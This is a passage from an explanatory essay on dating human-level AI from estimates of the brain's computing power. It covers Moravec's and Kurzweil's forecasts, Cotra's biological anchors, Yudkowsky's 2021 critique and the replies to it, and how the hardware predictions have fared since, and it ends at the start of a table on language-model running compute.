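# Forecasting AI from the Brain's Computing Power: Moravec, Kurzweil, Carlsmith and Yudkowsky

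## How Moravec and Kurzweil dated human-level AI from computer speed

Some forecasters have tried to date human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and working out when equally powerful computers will exist or become cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec began doing this in the 1970s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method widely known around 2000. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith re-examined the brain estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can use such estimates to predict when AI will arrive.

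Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. More recent authors usually use FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers written in the computer's version of scientific notation. An instruction and a FLOP differ, but the estimates are rough enough that the difference rarely matters. A brain-compute estimate is the number of operations per second that would let a computer perform tasks as well as a human brain, assuming it has the right software, and most of the disagreement has been about that assumption.

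The forecasts also rely on Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. In the mid-1960s he found that engineers were fitting twice as many transistors into a given area of chip every 12 months, and in the 1970s he lengthened the period to about 24 months, according to Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). Forecasters often use the name more loosely for the steady growth in how much computation a dollar buys.

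### The three-step argument

The method goes like this:

1. Estimate the brain's operations per second.
2. Extrapolate how many operations per second a fixed sum of money will buy.
3. Read off the year in which the two numbers meet.

If the brain performs R operations per second, the chosen sum buys C operations per second today, and C doubles every T years, then that sum will buy a computer as fast as the brain in T × log₂(R/C) years. Because of the logarithm, the date is not very sensitive to errors in R. A tenfold error moves it by 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years if computing power doubles every year, five years if it doubles every 18 months, and under seven if it doubles every two years.

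Kurzweil used this rule to answer a fellow panellist who suggested that he had underestimated the brain's complexity. In the exchange, printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that an error of a factor of a thousand would add nine years to his forecast, a factor of a million would add seventeen, and a factor of a billion would add twenty-six.

The rule applies only to errors in the brain estimate, and only while the growth continues. It doesn't account for software arriving late. The assumed budget also matters as much as the brain estimate. Going from a $10 million machine to a $1,000 one is a factor of 10,000, or about thirteen doublings, which takes about twenty years at 18 months per doubling.

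### Moravec's estimates

Moravec became interested in the question as a student at Stanford, while trying to make a computer steer a vehicle using a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each image. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he blamed the computers, which he thought were about a million times too weak. He compared AI research to attempts at flight without an adequate engine, writing that "with enough power anything will fly."

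Moravec reached the factor of a million in two ways. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one. His second method, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would put human equivalence within reach for a million dollars by the late 1980s.

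The calculation that made his name started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the best-understood pieces of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The version in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, runs as follows. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So:

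1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Moravec's method is clever because it estimates the computing needed to match what the retina does, without analyzing its parts. When one commentator objected that Moravec had left out the microtubules inside neurons, he replied that his comparison took the retina as a whole, so the figure already included anything that contributes to its output. But the estimate applies only to very efficient programs. It works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

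The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which also includes comments by the economist Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and rather uniform structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Carlsmith, in his 2020 report, also treated the retina's resemblance to the rest of the brain as a major uncertainty. Sandberg preferred to scale by number of neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would lower the estimate to 10¹² or 10¹³. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure was therefore too small, but his ratio makes it too large.) Sandberg's own count of signals between groups of cortical neurons came to 10¹⁶. Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as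 easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise computation per unit of tissue. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than average, and that he could not say which.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position. That made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, one thirtieth of his brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the fact that the two players were nearly equal as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so he could have made a brain estimate ten times higher fit equally well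 by assuming an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

Moravec's figures and dates changed over the years. The table combines his publications with his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Year | Brain estimate | Basis | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² operations per second | Switching events in the brain | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme, in about ten years |
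| 1978 | 4 × 10¹³ bits per second | Neurons as on-off switches | A million dollars' worth of computers, in about ten years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his date for a $1,000 machine hardly changed because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. His early dates failed because they assumed that somebody would pay for a giant AI machine, which he had stopped expecting by the mid-1980s.

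### What *Mind Children* predicted

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec announces that his 1988 book projects strong AI, meaning AI with the full range of human intelligence, for "2010 or thereabouts". The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and other readers objected that Moravec had made no such forecast.

The line they point to is about hardware. Moravec put the requirement for a humanlike machine at ten trillion operations per second. If computing kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Atkins (1999) had already quoted the same line in a mailing-list post, *Re: Hans Moravec*. The opening of *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) gives a later date for the robots themselves. Kirkus Reviews (1988)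 quoted it as "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years," which means by 2038. The book's description gives forty years, or 2028, as the limit for machines to reach human equivalence, which fits the date for the $1,000 computer.

So 2010 was a date for a supercomputer, and the text better supports Christiano's side. Moravec's other writing is consistent with this reading. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) predicted that robots would reason like people in 2030–2040. In 1998 Moravec explained why the supercomputer date was irrelevant: nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 2004 he recalled one detail differently, giving the 1988 forecast as a $10,000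 computer by about 2020 or 2030, but he did not mention AI in 2010 then either.

Yudkowsky's side has some support, because Moravec sometimes conflated the hardware date with the AI date. In the 1998 commentaries he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", and he sketched a model in which full AI arrives in the same year that a researcher's ordinary computer reaches 10⁸ MIPS. Atkins, however, was mistaken to complain that Moravec had pushed AI back by ten to thirty years by giving a date of 2040 in *Robot* (Moravec 1999). Atkins was comparing a date for machines of human intelligence with the older dates for hardware. Compared with the fifty years given on the book's first page, the date slipped by about two years.

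### Kurzweil's estimates

Kurzweil, who had built reading machines and speech recognisers, estimated the brain's computing power from its number of connections. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, one per firing. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every year, computers would reach Kurzweil's figure between seven and eight years after Moravec's.

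Kurzweil (2005) reached a slightly lower number on a different basis. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that a simulation reproducing what each brain region does would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For a simulation that also captures the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, he allowed another 1,000 calculations per signal and reached 10¹⁹. His forecasts use the 10¹⁶ figure.

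He was also bolder than Moravec about the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that the growth rate of speed per dollar was itself rising. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years from then to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The 2005 appendix gives a model of why. Suppose that the power of computers is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build them, and that W grows in proportion to that power. Then dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), the equation becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. Because the model assumes these proportionalities, it shows that his curve is coherent but not whether it will continue.

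His fitted curve for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

It gives almost exactly 10¹⁶ for 2023. Requiring 10¹⁹ instead moves the date to about 2031, a delay of about eight years, which is close to the nine he had quoted for a thousandfold error.

Elsewhere he was a little more optimistic. In Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a piece from *Forbes*, he used the semiconductor industry's projections to predict that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. His date for human-level AI was later. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes this test if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He allowed the roughly nine years between the two dates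 for developing the software.

### Hardware without software

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, doubted the conclusions of Moravec's 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the day could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

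The 1998 commentators made the same point. The physicist Wlodzislaw Duch recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but produced little. He wrote that an intelligent machine needs both speed and the proper structure.

Moravec argued that AI had seemed to stall because the computers available to its researchers had not become faster. In the 1950s they had the largest machines of the day, which provided a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Budgets then shrank as computers became cheaper, so a laboratory's PDP-10 in the 1970s, a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s and a $10,000 workstation a few years later all delivered about 1 MIPS. Computer power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed about the same. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, reaching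 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Progress in chess had never stalled, because manufacturers had lent chess researchers their best hardware for publicity.

Hanson found this provocative. He argued that if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of progress, a funder should dismiss nearly all researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that concentrating the equipment of all AI sites in 1% of them would multiply each one's power by 100, "about a seven year advantage", but that the political fallout would probably cost 90% of the funding. Hanson answered that by Moravec's logic the trade would still be worth making.

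In Moravec's model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Five hundred researchers with twice as much computing power each could do it in year 19. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have the necessary power in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. This is a substantial concession because it makes the date depend on how quickly researchers can run experiments, as well as on computing power. Hanson likewise said the model needed a production function relating successful trials to both computers and researchers.

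Hanson also asked whether Moravec's examples were representative. Progress in chess, vision, speech and handwriting had tracked computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to limit them. They had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was of encoded knowledge, and Moravec had no evidence about those problems. Moravec thought they had made "a giant mistake" by focusing on conscious thought, since most human competence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also supply that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that under current circumstances computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

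In the 1998 paper, Moravec discussed where the knowledge would come from, noting that programs were learning more and more of their content from examples and that a robot, unlike an animal, can copy what another has learned. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, to process the training data and distil the results into programs for ordinary machines. This arrangement separates running compute, the computation per second needed to operate a finished system, from training compute, the total computation used to produce it through learning. Moravec did not use this distinction in his forecast, which gives a date only for the robot's computer, and he never estimated how long the factory's computers would have to run.

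Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He considered the software more important and expected to get it by copying the brain. He argued that scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of scans were growing at a similar rate, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. In 2005 he predicted effective models of most of the brain within two decades. AI Impacts observed that this argument shows understanding growing fast "in some sense" but does not measure that growth in years or compare it with the growth of hardware. Doubling scan resolution doubles the data, but Kurzweil had no figure for how much data is needed to understand the brain. His 2029 date therefore rests on a much weaker extrapolation than his 2020 date.

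Yudkowsky raised a different objection with Kurzweil in person, at a talk in about 2004. He asked why Kurzweil's charts continued smoothly for decades after machines matched people. Once AIs thought thousands of times faster than humans, they could spend thousands of subjective years on chip design, and the old doubling time should break down. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Kurzweil replied that faster research by AIs is what will keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky thought this confused the graph with its cause. Human researchers had produced the trend, so replacing them with something far faster should change it. The objection doesn't affect the 2020 and 2029 dates, since both fall before machines take over the research. It applies to later dates on Kurzweil's curve, such as 2049 for a $1,000 computer equal to all human brains together.

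## Yudkowsky's 2021 case against brain-based dates, and the replies

Moravec and Kurzweil both turned a brain estimate into a date. Carlsmith, in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, made only the estimate and did not use it to forecast when AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did that in a 2020 draft report, which Yudkowsky attacked in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a newer name for strong AI, but the difference matters little to the dispute.

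### How Cotra got from the brain to 2050

Moravec had asked when a computer as fast as the brain would become cheap. By 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks, which get their abilities from training, and training takes far more computation than running the finished network for a while. Cotra therefore estimated training compute:

1. Start from the brain's FLOP/s and guess the running compute of a network that could do transformative work, and from that its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
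2. Estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs.
3. Multiply to get the training compute.
4. Project the price of computing, developers' spending and algorithmic progress, and find when somebody could afford the training.

Yudkowsky's dialogue gives her figures as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹³ training updates. If the network has to run for H seconds per update, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP. The total is 10²⁹ FLOP if the network can learn from one second of activity, and 10³⁵ if it must work for a million seconds (about twelve days) before anyone can tell whether it did well. The choice of H can therefore matter more than the brain estimate, since it changes the total by a factor of a million here, while Kurzweil's brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ is only 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure.

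Cotra spread her probability over several values of H and over other biological anchors, which are quantities from biology used to guess how much computation AI will require. These included the computation a brain performs while growing up and the computation evolution used to produce brains. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who defended her framework in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, said she gave about even odds that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. At two and a half years per halving, the requirement falls about 4,000-fold in thirty years.

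In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rounds the median to 2050.

Yudkowsky himself wrote the lines for "OpenPhil", a speaker in his dialogue. The actual replies came in the comments and from Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who published *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) later the same month.

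### Hardware is only one of three unknowns

Yudkowsky's basic argument applies equally to Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra:

- The date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge.
- Only the available hardware has a graph that anyone can extrapolate.
- Ignorance of either of the others is enough to spoil the date.

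Yudkowsky concludes that even careful estimates about chips and neurons cannot produce a date for AI. He illustrates this with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is now.

Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting under the post, replied that compute deserved most of the modelling effort because it had changed the most. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. He also attributed some software progress to hardware, since faster machines let researchers run more experiments and make it worthwhile to invent algorithms that need a lot of compute. Because spending on compute was then growing so fast, he thought forecasters should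 put extra probability on the following decade.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces a steady stream of new algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't show that algorithms matter little. Shulman agreed that growth figures alone could not settle the question and pointed to experiments that run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

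Paul Christiano had commissioned one such experiment in chess. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. By Christiano's account, modern algorithms would have cut the spending on compute needed to win in 1995 by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000. This favours Shulman, but Christiano added that software looks far more important if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because the old algorithms basically cannot reach it with any amount of compute.

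I think Shulman is right that compute is the best single thing to track. But that doesn't mean anyone knows how much of it AGI needs, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on this point. A chess programmer knows what rating counts as winning, whereas Cotra had to get the corresponding number for AGI from biology, so the remaining dispute is whether biology can supply it.

### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky asks why a prediction from FLOP/s is any better, since both rely on matching the brain's consumption of a resource. He thinks the energy version sounds absurd only because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation, and he expects learning more would reveal differences just as large.

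Karnofsky answered by listing what would have to be true for him to take a power-based forecast seriously:

- There is a sensible way to count only the power that does useful computation.
- AI performance improves systematically as this power increases.
- AI is just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption.
- AI is just starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech, which evolution probably worked hard on.
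- AI seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around insect-level consumption.
- No better measure with the same properties is available.

He thinks computation has these properties, and that power would matter mainly because it allows more computation. He also sees more reason to expect programmers to roughly match the brain's use of computation than to expect engineers to match its use of power.

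This is a good answer to the charge that the two comparisons are equally arbitrary, but it is weaker as support for a particular number. The insect comparison is the most directly relevant to choosing a number, because it matches an animal's consumption with that of a machine of similar ability, but Karnofsky offered no measurements for it.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, restated the objection in the comments, arguing that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence by different routes, so the computation one route needs is little guide to what the other needs. Karnofsky replied that he still guessed people would need no more computation than evolution did. This guess gives only an upper bound, which is a weaker claim than a median estimate.

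### Too high, or uninformative?

Yudkowsky also argued that the biological figures are predictably too high. People keep learning about intelligence and rarely forget what they have learned, so the most efficient known way of building a mind needs less and less computing power. Any estimate that assumes today's most efficient method will therefore exceed what is needed by the time somebody succeeds.

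His example is an estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He says he dismissed it at the time as ridiculously large, since its appeal was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. He did not foresee that researchers would turn to gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, but he expected them to find a method that needed less computation than evolution. He expected a more efficient method to make Cotra's figure too high as well. In his view, she would be right about gradient descent on brain-sized networks only if AGI came before anyone found a better method.

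Karnofsky accepted much of this and said it was already in the draft. He reads Cotra's estimate as a soft upper bound, meaning that AI will probably need no more than the estimated amount and may need far less. He quotes Cotra as writing that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken "that route or any cheaper route". On this reading, a new kind of AI would bring the date forward without making the calculation useless.

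But Cotra listed considerations pushing the other way and concluded that her final dates were most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate" rather than a bound. She expected the model to be too optimistic about dates as early as 2025, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even if compute did not, and too pessimistic about dates as late as 2075, because people would probably have found a different path by then. So Karnofsky's reading is a fair account of the calculation, but Yudkowsky did not misrepresent Cotra by treating 2050 as a median.

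A soft upper bound also depends on the compute-heavy route working at all. Yudkowsky doubted this, suspecting that the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level if developers scaled it up to Cotra's brain-like size. Karnofsky thought that something close to that architecture would probably be enough, given decades of further work on methods and training environments. Knowing the brain's FLOP/s could not have settled this factual disagreement.

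The doubt is also a problem for Yudkowsky, as his imagined opponent argues in the dialogue. If the route works, the estimate is a soft upper bound and therefore informative. If it might not work, AGI might need more computation than Cotra thought, and the estimate is no longer predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. One is that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and the other is that Cotra's dates look too late given his own view of AI. After this concession, his case for earlier dates rests on his own model of AI, which he does not set out in numbers.

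Karnofsky thought an objection from a commenter called greghb was stronger than Yudkowsky's. Greghb argued that the bottleneck might be training data and environments. Language models can learn from the huge supply of existing text, but nobody knew what data would teach a system to do transformative work, or whether existing text contained enough of the right information. Karnofsky agreed that this could be a major obstacle, but expected that several decades and a lot of money would probably overcome it.

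### How efficient are brains?

Yudkowsky was very confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as capable as a human one using fewer operations per second than the brain. One reason is that neurons are slow. Few can fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking the steps in turn, but a parallel machine cannot in general speed up a task whose steps depend on each other. Running a spreadsheet on processors that take 100 steps a second might require a billion of them, but that number would not measure how hard spreadsheets are to compute.

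He also argued that recently evolved traits tend to be poorly optimized. The enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, is more than 1.5 billion years old and close to perfectly efficient. He said that brains use about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for their computation, and that general intelligence is far newer than neurons.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, challenged this. Cells use about one ATP molecule per bit to copy DNA, an amount of energy he puts within a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, the physical minimum for erasing a bit. He also argued that the usual figure for the limit is too low for real computers, because it holds only for operations that are infinitely slow or wrong half the time. He thought brains were already close to the practical physical limits and that chips were approaching them.

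Another commenter replied that Cannell was defending the wrong kind of efficiency, because brains may use little energy per operation and still use far more operations than a task needs. I think this is right, so Cannell's argument weakens Yudkowsky's thermodynamic evidence but not his point about slow neurons. Cannell's conclusion partly supports Yudkowsky anyway. If hardware is near parity with the brain, most of the remaining uncertainty is about software, which the brain's FLOP/s cannot measure.

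Even if Yudkowsky is right about what is possible in principle, the first AGI might not be that well designed. Karnofsky said he would not bet on AGI in the coming decades having software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's.

### Platt's law

Charles Platt observed, half-seriously, that forecasts of strong AI always place it about thirty years away. The writer Vernor Vinge cited him in a 1993 speech whose abstract predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of 2050, fits this pattern exactly, and Yudkowsky suggested that its adjustable assumptions had again allowed a psychologically comfortable number. He concluded that basing dates on the brain's computing power had failed each time and would fail again.

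Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, checked Platt's law against the predictions that AI Impacts had collected. He first drew the law's line over the data and thought it held up well for a half-joking law. After Karnofsky disagreed, Barnett fitted a regression. The trend line did not match Platt's and implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be for a date more than thirty years away. When he dropped every prediction of a date after 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, the match was tolerable, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. So forecasters tend to say "a few decades", but the data don't show that they consistently say thirty years.

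Karnofsky also denied that readers of the report had to accept that number. His own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and arrived at fifteen years or less.

Karnofsky disagreed more deeply about whether the past forecasts had failed. He took Moravec's prediction to be 2010–2020 and called it impressive for a forecast made in 1988 about a technology with no roadmap. Most people at the time, he argued, would have said that AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If AI arrived around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec would have been much closer than they were, and an earlier arrival would make his forecast look better still. Karnofsky conceded more than he needed to by using 2010–2020, since Moravec's text fits a date between 2028 and 2040 better.

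Christiano made the related complaint that anyone who says a method never works should compare it with another method, which Yudkowsky had not done. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that pointing out a bad method can be useful even without a full replacement. That seems fair, but Yudkowsky's title calls the approach "The Trick That Never Works," and Christiano was asking for the track record behind that claim.

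### Go and GPT-2 with old methods

Yudkowsky tried running Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress backwards. If better algorithms halve the compute a task needs every two to three years, then older algorithms should be able to do the same task with a modest amount of extra compute. He drew two consequences:

- Developers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute and no technique invented after 2017. They would have had to do without the transformer, the network design it uses.
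- They could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and only the technology of 2006.

Yudkowsky found both unbelievable. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers, and larger networks often gave no better results. The winning entry in a well-known 2007 machine-learning contest averaged 107 models, because there was no standard way to use that much computation to make one better model. In his view, progress consists largely of finding methods that can use more compute at all, and a steady halving of the compute required does not account for that. He left his imagined opponent's defence blank, noting that he could not predict it.

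Cotra supplied one in the comments. She based her requirement for a given year on what a good team about the size of AlphaGo's could achieve if it started that year, had two to five years to work, and could buy as much compute as it liked at that year's prices. The team could invent new algorithms as well as use published ones. She thought such a team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios.

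This deals with the literal version of Yudkowsky's test, but the assumption is hard to check because nobody can observe what a well-funded team would have achieved in 2006. Kokotajlo, who broadly supported Cotra, thought a halving every two and a half years described ordinary progress and left out the larger breakthroughs that happen roughly once a decade.

Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed a way to reconcile the two sides. He suggested that each algorithm improves with compute over some range and then levels off, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Performance could then follow compute fairly smoothly even though no single algorithm does. Kosoy pointed out that Cotra's main calculation would still be in doubt, because it extrapolates the training needs of 2020's networks to brain size. If those networks level off before reaching that size, their successors may have quite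 different needs.

Alexander used Go to put the general case for Cotra's model. A program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, though it would need more compute than exists in the world. Every cleverer method therefore does something already possible with less compute, which is algorithmic progress, and Cotra's model includes that. He then gave the same reasoning to an imaginary Victorian scientist, who argues that you could always stand a ship on its end and climb it into space, so reaching space is only a matter of more efficient ships. As the parody shows, the defence is weak because every discovery can be called an efficiency gain, but that gives no reason to expect the gains to arrive at a steady rate.

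### What the forecast was for

Several of these disputes are about facts: whether 2020's architectures would keep improving, how much of AI's progress comes from compute, and how soon a new approach will displace deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Karnofsky noted that deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he thought it wrong to be confident that it would be replaced by 2040.

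The remaining disagreement is about what to do with a poor estimate. Karnofsky valued the report as a tool for people who began by assuming that transformative AI is too remote to think about, but he did not think it gave people with other grounds for expecting AI soon a reason to change their minds. Kokotajlo wanted a probability for each year because people have to decide whether to go to graduate school or which research project to start, and he knew of no better framework for estimating those probabilities.

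Yudkowsky thought the number did harm even with wide error bars. He thought that a long report full of alternative calculations gains authority from its length, and that so much uncertainty should have led people to discard the model. He recommended planning as if there will be no more than two years' warning. He admitted that he must have implicit probabilities, with a median well before 2050, but he refused to put figures on them.

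Yudkowsky was partly answering people who had told him to move towards Open Philanthropy's dates to the extent that he was unsure of his own. In the dialogue, a character called Humbali makes that argument, claiming that a more spread-out forecast is a humbler one. Yudkowsky replies that a spread-out forecast also implies confidence about something. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is extremely spread out, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Being unsure is a reason to move towards 2050 in particular only if the calculation behind that date is worth something. Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy itself had not argued like Humbali, and Karnofsky, in his reply, did not ask Yudkowsky to defer to its dates.

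## How the forecasts and the criticisms have fared since 2021

Each hardware forecast included a speed, a price and a year, so anyone can check it. The forecast dates for human-level AI are harder to score, because people disagree about whether it already exists.

### Hardware dates

Moravec's 1988 forecast of a $10 million supercomputer performing 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 came true early. In 2004 he noted that several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had reached it by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says that Moravec "just about nailed this part" but gives the year as 2008, several years too late. He may have confused this milestone with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which a supercomputer first passed in 2008.

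Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, which was more than 200 times too high. That year Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 3080, at $699, with a specified speed of about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 4 × 10¹³ for $1,000. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which these cards perform several times faster, but this makes up only a small part of the shortfall.

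Computing became cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil's fitted curve predicted. On the curve, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling every 16 months, compared with about every 12 on the curve. At the slower rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2030. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

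Moravec's later target, 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 by about 2030, looks likely to be met. Nvidia's RTX 5080, launched at $999 in 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and more than 10¹⁴ in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The rest of the computer costs extra, and shops have often charged more than the list price, but four years remain before 2030. Specialised data-centre chips are no cheaper for their speed. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At $30,000, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s provides about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000.

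### What it takes to run a language model

Checking the brain estimates requires a machine that does what a brain does, and the closest thing available is a large language model. Its running compute is easy to approximate. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so:

running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

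Two developers published the sizes of large models in 2024. The table compares the computing power needed to run these models at an assumed 50 tokens per second with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain.

| Model | Active parameters | Running compute | Compared with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
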